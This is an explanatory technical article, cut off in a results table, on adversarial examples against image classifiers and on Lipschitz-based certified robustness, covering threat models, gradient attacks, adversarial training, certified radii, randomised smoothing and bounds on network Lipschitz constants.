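# Lipschitz and gradient-norm regularisation against adversarial examples

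## What are adversarial examples, and how can a classifier's stability be measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen to make a classifier err. In the standard cases, which come from image recognition, the altered photograph looks the same to a person as the original, but the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability bounds, also mentions audio perturbations too faint to hear through a loudspeaker and perturbations that displace the boxes an object detector draws. Random noise rarely causes such errors unless it is large, so testing with ordinary noise reveals little about the worst case.

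Some defences against adversarial examples limit how quickly a classifier's output varies with its input. If the output can change only slowly around an image, a small perturbation cannot change the classifier's answer. Lipschitz bounds, gradient norms and Fisher information all measure this rate of change, but they differ considerably in what they guarantee.

### From image to decision

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

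p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The usual training loss for an image of true class y is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, which here is 2. When the margin is used to measure correctness, it is instead the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so a negative margin means an error. The inputs at which the two top logits tie form the decision boundary, and an adversarial perturbation pushes an image across it.

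Converting a margin into a distance between images requires knowing how fast the logits change from one image to the other. The margin alone is not enough, because multiplying every logit by ten raises the margin in the example from 2 to 20, and the first probability to almost exactly 1, without changing any decision or moving the boundary.

### Threat models

Measuring robustness requires a definition of a "small" perturbation, which the threat model provides. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of valid images within a distance ε of the original, and any image in that set which the classifier assigns to a wrong class is an adversarial example. The two most common distances in the literature are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change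 to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so it limits the overall change, which an attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein test at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The two radii allow different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255, for example, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless its norm and radius are reported with it.

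Both norms only approximate whether two images look the same to a person, and the approximation fails at large radii. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier already shows the problem, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated. Let the score be w·x + b, with one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker does best to move every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, because then no contribution cancels another. The total shift is

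ε (|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

For an MNIST-sized input of 784 pixels, with every weight of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel can shift the score by only 0.01, but together they can shift it by 7.84. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.28, or 28 times smaller. With weights of the same magnitude on a CIFAR-sized input, the worst case grows to 30.7, although no coordinate moves any further. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to adversarial perturbations, and high-dimensional inputs are more vulnerable.

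Under an ℓ2 limit, the perturbation that changes the score most points along w, and the shift is ε‖w‖₂. The weights should therefore be measured in the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. Since w is the gradient of the score, the same rule holds approximately for a curved function near a given input, with the gradient at that input in place of w.

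Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but they justify it because MNIST pixels are effectively either ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits easily.

They also attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to the same mechanism, because designers favour nearly linear units, which are easier to train. The success of attacks built on a linear approximation is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, since a crude approximation can be good enough to find an error. Mądry and colleagues later observed that the loss is often close to linear within small ℓ∞ balls, but that the linear approximation becomes unreliable as the balls grow.

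### How researchers found the problem

Two groups discovered the weakness independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated it as a security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their attacker used gradient descent to minimise the classifier's score for "malicious", while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. The attack soon caused a linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7. They also tested detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a file past a linear model. An attacker who did not know the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 samples.

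Biggio and colleagues' neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because gradient descent had stalled. The score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, the attack could move it again.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that the altered images were in some cases indistinguishable from the originals by eye, and that one altered image often fooled several networks with different architectures or training data. Szegedy's group also looked for a cause. According to Brau and colleagues, the group bounded how much each layer can amplify a change to its input (its Lipschitz constant, which later work would try to control) and found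 the bounds to be very large. Brau and colleagues take this as an explanation of why nearly identical images can get such different scores. That is a little strong, because a large upper bound allows instability but doesn't show that it occurs.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the linear argument applied to a network. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and take one full-sized step:

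x + ε sign(∇ₓL)

For logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. For a deep network it is only an approximation, which projected gradient descent (PGD) refines. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the allowed ball and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD projects the result back into it, in the ℓ∞ case by clipping each coordinate. Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

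PGD has weak points of its own. Its user must choose a step size, and the cross-entropy loss has an almost vanishing gradient once the probability of the true class is close to 1. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove such choices. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure on a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when someone rescales all the logits;
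- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses random search on the scores and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Across 49 published deterministic models, it measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

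Adversarial training turns the attack into a way of training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Training can fail if the inner attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at larger radii overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

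Even PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note. PGD may have missed a worse perturbation even when this bound is low.

### Three measures of stability

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a function f as K-Lipschitz if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v, and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K. The constant is global if u and v range over all inputs and local if they range over a region, such as the ball of radius ε around one image. The norms on the two sides may differ. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the ℓ2 constant equals the largest ℓ2 norm of the gradient over the domain. Dividing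 a margin by a suitable Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same.

The gradient norm is the size of the input gradient, which is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the image. Researchers measure it in the dual of the norm that the threat model uses to limit perturbations. Multiplying it by ε gives a first-order estimate of how much the worst perturbation of size ε can add to the loss. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, and gradient-norm regularisation adds it to the training loss as a penalty. It describes the slope only at the image itself, and the slope may be quite different elsewhere in the ε-ball around the image.

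The input Fisher information matrix describes how the predicted distribution over all classes changes with the input, whereas the input gradient describes how the loss for one label changes. For a small perturbation δ, the matrix gives the size of the change in the distribution to second order, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the distribution changes fastest. The matrix can be computed without the true label but, like the input gradient, it describes the classifier at only one input point.

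### Empirical and certified robustness

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and on which no perturbation of size up to ε changes its answer. They cite the result that complete verification of common ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy directly for a large network and instead bound it from above and below. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This is an upper bound, because a better attack may break more of them. Certified robust accuracy gives a lower bound by counting only the correctly classified inputs for which there is a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the answer. A better proof may cover more inputs.

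The verified lower bound on robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy on that test set lies within a 0.64-point range. Without a verified bound, the true robust accuracy could be much lower than the empirical figure. For one CIFAR-10 defence in the same evaluation, measured robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 0.00% under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

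Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability logically independent, and give an example of each without the other. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool, but its owner has no practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives an input's exact distance to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny. With the weights of the earlier example, an image whose score is 0.5 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5/78.4, or about 0.0064, from the boundary, so its certificate covers less than two brightness steps out of 255.

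The independence concerns whether a method of proof exists, but the two measures are still related at a fixed radius. A valid certificate at ε implies that every attack within ε fails, so certified robust accuracy can never exceed empirical robust accuracy for the same test set and threat model. A certificate can also hold for a wrong prediction, in which case it proves that the model gives the same wrong label to every image within ε. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only predictions that are both correct and certified.

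## When does a Lipschitz bound prove that a prediction cannot change?

To change a classifier's answer, a perturbation has to move the logits far enough for another class to overtake the winner. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the logits can move, so it rules out every perturbation too short to close the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the formula for the ℓ2 norm. Let m be the margin at an image, and let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the map from images to logits. (From here on L is a Lipschitz constant and not the training loss.) Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

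m / (√2 · L)

changes the predicted class. The margin comes from one forward pass, and a single value of L serves every image.

### The proof, and an example

Let z(x) be the vector of logits at the image x, c the predicted class and j any other class. The prediction stays the same as long as z_c − z_j stays positive for every j.

1. A perturbation δ changes the logits by some vector u = z(x + δ) − z(x). By the definition of L, its length ‖u‖₂ is at most L‖δ‖₂.
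2. The lead changes by u_c − u_j, which is the inner product of u with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂.
3. The lead over every rival was at least m before the perturbation. It stays positive as long as √2 · L‖δ‖₂ is smaller than m, which is the condition above.

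The factor √2 corresponds to the worst case for a logit change of fixed L2 norm, in which the predicted class's logit falls by L‖δ‖₂/√2, another class's logit rises by the same amount, and all other logits stay the same. The proof does not depend on the source of δ, so the certificate covers random noise and sensor faults as well as attacks.

Suppose a classifier outputs the logits 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and L = 1. The margin is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin to 8 and L to 10, so the radius is still 0.57. Dividing them all by 100 would make L small, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor. Neither L nor the margin alone therefore determines the radius.

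Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 photograph to show how misleading a margin can be. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its logits never change by more than its input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, although its margin was only about 0.34 by the formula above.

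The certificate uses logits because applying softmax first gives a smaller radius. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so the probabilities also have a known bound and the same formula applies. In the example, the top two probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.28, and the formula gives a radius of 0.48, compared with 0.57 from the logits. Multiplying the logits by 10 brings the probability margin close to its maximum of 1 but raises the bound to 5, so the radius drops to 0.14. Both certificates are valid, but the one based on probabilities gets weaker as the classifier becomes more confident, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

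### Why some papers divide by 2L

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, divide the margin by 2L instead of √2 · L. L means different things in the two formulas. In the √2 · L formula, Tsuzuku and colleagues use L to bound the change in the whole logit vector. If L instead bounds the change in each logit separately, the top logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by L‖δ‖, so the margin can shrink by 2L‖δ‖. Finlay and colleagues' measurements fit the second meaning, since they record the largest gradient of any single output.

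Confusing the Lipschitz constant of each logit with the joint constant of the logit vector can invalidate a certificate. For example, suppose a classifier has one input coordinate x and two logits, z_1 = x and z_2 = −x. Each logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the joint constant is √2. At x = 1 the margin is 2 and the boundary is at distance 1. Dividing the margin by twice the separate constant, 2/(2 · 1), or by √2 times the joint constant, 2/(√2 · √2), gives the correct distance. Using the separate constant in the joint formula gives 2/√2, or about 1.41, which wrongly certifies points beyond the boundary. The opposite mistake, dividing by twice the joint constant, is safe but reduces the certified radius by about 29%.

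A theorem by Luo and colleagues covers both cases. If L is a Lipschitz constant with the ℓp norm on both inputs and logits, the divisor is 2^(1 − 1/p) · L, which is √2 · L for ℓ2 and 2L for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ factor is the same as for separate bounds because the ℓ∞ norm of the logit change is the largest change in any one logit.

A sharper version treats each rival class separately. In most networks, the last layer computes logit j as an inner product with a weight vector w_j. If L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, the lead of logit c over logit j can shrink by at most L_sub · ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ per unit of perturbation. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version to compute their certificates. Its radius is never smaller than that of the √2 formula with L = L_sub · ‖W‖₂, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of the last layer's weight matrix, because ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ is at most √2 · ‖W‖₂.

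When each class has its own rate, the runner-up does not always limit the radius. In the example with logits 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, suppose the lead over the second class can shrink at a rate of at most 0.5 and the lead over the third at a rate of at most 1.4. The input must then move at least 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 before the second class can catch up, and at least 1.7/1.4 ≈ 1.21 before the third can. The radius is therefore 1.21, set by the third class even though its logit is lower.

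### Bounding the slope only near the image

A global constant has to hold everywhere, including places far from any image of interest. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a certificate that needs a bound only inside a ball around the image. For a ball of radius R, let G_j(R) be the largest value that ‖∇z_c(y) − ∇z_j(y)‖ takes at any point y in the ball, measured in the dual norm. The prediction then cannot change within a distance of

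min { R, the smallest value over rivals j of (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / G_j(R) }

and one may choose whichever R makes this largest.

The change in the lead from x to x + δ is the integral of its slope along the straight line between them. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz to pairs of dual norms, this change is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient norm on the line. That norm is at most G_j(R) as long as the line stays inside the ball. G_j(R) does not bound the gradient outside the ball, so the certified radius can never exceed R.

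A larger R raises the cap on the certified radius, but the larger ball may include steeper regions that raise the gradient bound. Suppose the lead over the only rival is 0.8, and the largest gradient norm is 1 within radius 0.5, 1.25 within radius 1, and 4 within radius 2. With R = 0.5, the gradient bound would allow a radius of 0.8/1 = 0.8, but the cap reduces it to 0.5. R = 1 gives 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, the largest of the three, and R = 2 gives 0.8/4 = 0.2.

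Hein and Andriushchenko argue for the local version on the grounds that an ideal robust classifier has almost constant scores within each class and changes sharply between classes. A global constant describes only the sharp transitions. For example, suppose the lead stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.9 from the image, then falls with a slope of 10 and reaches zero at distance 1. The global certificate is 1/10 = 0.1, while the local certificate is 0.9 because the slope is zero throughout the ball of that radius.

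Their theorem also bounds the size of the difference between two gradients, whereas the 2L formula adds their sizes. These two quantities can differ greatly. For example, if the logits are z_1 = 100x + 1 and z_2 = 100x, the 2L formula certifies a radius of only 1/200, even though z_1 exceeds z_2 by 1 everywhere and the prediction never changes.

In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds that Szegedy's group had proposed. The improvement came from a smaller region, the use of gradient differences and a less crude calculation. Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates for a different network suggest that the smaller region may contribute little, since the exact global and local constants would have given radii that differed by a factor of only 1.13. The theorem is also hard to apply. It requires scores with continuous derivatives, which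 networks with the usual ReLU activation do not have, so Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation to ReLU. They computed the bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers.

All these formulas require an upper bound on the slope. Neither the gradient at the image itself nor the largest gradient among many sampled points is such a bound, because the slope may be steeper at a point that was not sampled. If the true constant is twice the sampled one, the formula gives a radius twice as large as the true constant justifies. Finlay and colleagues describe their robustness guarantees as verifiable, but they estimate the constant from the largest gradient found on a set of images, and acknowledge that this is an underestimate. Luo and colleagues also distinguish estimates from certificates when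 they discuss CLEVER, a method that extrapolates a local constant statistically from sampled gradients. Its estimates are often close, but they do not prove that the prediction cannot change.

### When the certificate equals the true distance

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a small radius does not show that an adversarial example is near. The radius equals the distance if the lead shrinks at the maximum permitted rate along the whole shortest path to the boundary. A linear classifier meets this condition because its slope is the same everywhere. For a linear classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko's formula gives the exact distance in any norm, provided that the perturbed input may take any value. If the input must be a valid image, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot use some of the points in the ball, and the true distance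 may be larger.

For curved boundaries, consider a two-class classifier with a single score F, positive for one class and negative for the other. If F is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value is at most the distance to the boundary. The two are equal everywhere only if F is the signed distance, which is the distance with a plus sign on one side of the boundary and a minus sign on the other. The signed distance has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere, while the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz function can be shorter.

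A circular boundary of radius 1 around the origin shows the difference. The score F(x) = ‖x‖₂ − 1 is a signed distance, so at a point 3 units from the origin it equals 2, the true distance to the boundary. The score tanh(‖x‖₂ − 1) has the same boundary and is also 1-Lipschitz, but it flattens out farther from the boundary. At the same point it equals 0.96, so it certifies less than half of the true distance. Scaling it up does not help, because its slope at the boundary is already 1 and a steeper score would no longer be 1-Lipschitz.

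Brau and colleagues call models designed to have this property signed distance classifiers. They state that if a smooth score's gradient has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary, the score equals the signed distance near the boundary. The certificate there is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so no attack is needed to find that length. This equality is guaranteed only near the boundary. If the gradient becomes shorter further away, the certificate for images there will be smaller than their true distance.

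On ordinary networks, the radius certified by even an exact local Lipschitz constant appears to be smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared estimates of this radius with the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary. On a network for 28 × 28 images with no special training, the perturbations were 1.82 times the radius. Training the same network for large certificates reduced the ratio to 1.15. Both ratios are estimates. They may be too low because sampled gradients understate the constant, or too high because DeepFool may miss a smaller perturbation.

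### Randomised smoothing is the same argument

Some certificates require no knowledge of the network's Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing takes any base classifier and builds a new one from it. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, asks which class the base classifier would return most often over all such noisy copies, and returns that class. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

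R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

Cohen and colleagues derived the radius from a result in hypothesis testing, but it is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that return class A with probability p at x, the one whose probability falls most under this move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of class A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), so for any base classifier the score Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. By the same argument in reverse, the score rises by at most the same amount, so it is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image. Salman, Yang and colleagues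 (2019) proved the guarantee in this shorter way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

We can treat the scores Φ⁻¹(p_i) as logits. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so the 2L formula applies with L = 1/σ. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) by 2/σ gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

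Since the constant depends only on the noise, the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which no other certified defence had scaled to at the time. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also lowers p_A because the base classifier must recognise noisier images. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25. It classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certificate at that radius. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, and the two figures were 44% and 12%.

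Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities at x. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed answer changes. For a particular base classifier, the smoothed answer may still stay the same much further out. For a linear base classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves every decision unchanged, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

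No one can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by classifying a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, and both bounds can be estimated from the samples at any confidence level below 100%. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, but only because of the sampling. If the estimated bounds are correct, the guarantee covers every perturbation within R.

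The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to all n noisy copies. If the true probability of class A is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so at a failure rate of 0.1% the lower bound on p_A is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001. For n = 1,000 it is 0.9931. Taking 1 minus this as the upper bound on p_B, and σ = 0.5, gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as many forward passes but raises the radius only to 1.91. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, so it proves nothing about a system that deploys the base classifier alone.

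### What a valid certificate leaves open

The theorems concern real numbers, but a certifier is a program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. The mathematics was sound, but the code did not implement it correctly. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

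A correctly computed certificate still proves only that the prediction is stable. Tsuzuku and colleagues measure the margin from the true class, which is possible on a labelled test set, and a positive radius then proves that the classifier is right throughout the ball. In use there is no label, so the program can only measure the lead of the predicted class, and it certifies confident errors too. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class when the prediction is made, which no existing method does.

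Stability isn't always desirable either. Hein and Andriushchenko report that changing their regularised classifiers' predictions took perturbations so large that the altered image really did look like another class. The prediction should change in such cases, and a certificate that covered these perturbations would guarantee a wrong prediction. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label, which is stable at every radius.

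A certificate is also specific to its norm. If no coordinate of a perturbation exceeds a in absolute value, its ℓ2 length is at most a√d, where d is the number of coordinates. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, and in general no more. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255, roughly a twelfth of the usual test radius of 8/255. Stored images change in whole brightness steps of 1/255, so this ℓ∞ radius permits no change. The ℓ2 certificate does cover some changes to stored images, such as 35 steps in one coordinate or one step in each of 1,000 coordinates.

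Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into this problem on 28 × 28 images, where their median certificate was an ℓ2 radius of 1.02. That converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. On the same architecture, a method by Kolter and Wong that needs far more computation had already certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 loses just as much. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the entire perturbation into one coordinate.

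A network with a small converted radius may still withstand ℓ∞ attacks, and a bound computed directly for ℓ∞ may prove it. For this bound, Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference, which is less than √d times the ℓ2 norm unless all its coordinates have the same magnitude. For a linear classifier that puts equal weight on 100 of the 3,072 coordinates and none on the rest, the ℓ1 norm is 10 times the ℓ2 norm instead of 55.4 times, so the direct certificate is about 5.5 times larger than the converted one.

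## How tightly can a network's Lipschitz constant be computed?

Any network of linear and ReLU layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but training does not compute it. A certificate therefore requires an upper bound on the constant, and if that bound is five times the true value, every certified radius is one fifth of what the true value would give.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Luo and colleagues prove that if one function has Lipschitz constant K₁ and the next has K₂, applying both in turn multiplies distances by at most K₁K₂. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W. The bias b has no effect because it shifts all outputs equally. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the bound is therefore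 the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms.

Multiplying the layers' spectral norms takes little compute, but the resulting bound is usually far too large. One reason is that a layer stretches its input by its full spectral norm only in certain directions, which can differ between layers. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together return every input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

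The other reason is that the product ignores which ReLU units are on. The absolute value function can be written as a small network:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x|. Its first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and its second layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant is 1, because exactly one of the two units is on for any nonzero x, so the slope is 1 or −1. Ten such blocks in a row still compute |x|, so the true constant stays at 1, while the product bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Merging the neighbouring linear layers of consecutive blocks does not tighten the bound, because each merged matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 2.

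Random networks show a similar gap. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied wide networks with a single output, no biases and random weights like those used to start training. They proved that, with high probability, the ℓ2 constant of such a network with d inputs and D hidden layers is √(d(1 + ln D)) up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only 1.8. A large square matrix with these weights has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the nine extra layers multiply the product bound by about 11,600. The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

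### Exact computation is NP-hard

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs that activate the same units, and its exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear pieces. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units each has 2³⁸⁴ possible on-off patterns, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Most of these never occur for any input, but finding out which ones do is hard.

According to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Even the time needed for an approximation can grow quickly. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran SeqLip, Virmaux and Scaman's estimation method, on random networks, it took under 3 seconds for 25 layers of 10 neurons but exceeded a ten-minute limit for 5 layers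 of 20 neurons.

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is easy to find, because the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input is one. A certificate needs an upper bound. Estimates from sampled gradients, such as CLEVER, do not give one, so a certificate has to come from a method designed never to underestimate the constant.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses information about how the layers interact that the product bound discards. For any two inputs to the network, let v be the difference between the values that enter a given ReLU unit, and a the difference between the values that leave it. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and v, and a(v − a) is never negative. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative coefficient, adds them up and searches for coefficients with which the sum proves a bound on the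 whole network's Lipschitz constant.

For the |x| network this can be done by hand. Let s be the change in x, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two units. The units' inputs change by s and −s, so a(s − a) and b(−s − b) are both non-negative. The network's output changes by a + b. With a weight of 2 on each inequality,

s² − (a + b)² = (s − a + b)² + 2a(s − a) + 2b(−s − b)

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the output never changes by more than the input does. This proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is exact, whereas the product bound was 2.

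In a larger network a computer has to find the weights. It looks for the largest number F such that

‖input change‖² − F · ‖output change‖² − (the weighted sum of the inequalities)

cannot be negative, whatever the changes in the input and the units. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F. The expression is quadratic, so the condition is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. That makes the search a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. The result may still be too large, because the program allows combinations of unit changes that no real pair of inputs produces.

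LipSDP has one version with a separate weight for every neuron and another with a single weight per layer, which needs less computation. The table shows Xu and Sivaranjani's measurements for a random ReLU network with 5 inputs, 2 outputs and 20 layers of 40 neurons. The last three rows are for their own method, which bounds the constant only within a ball around one input.

| Method | Upper bound | Time | Where it holds |
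|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 5,187 | not reported | everywhere |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 10.9 | 32 s | everywhere |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 3.19 | 51 s | everywhere |
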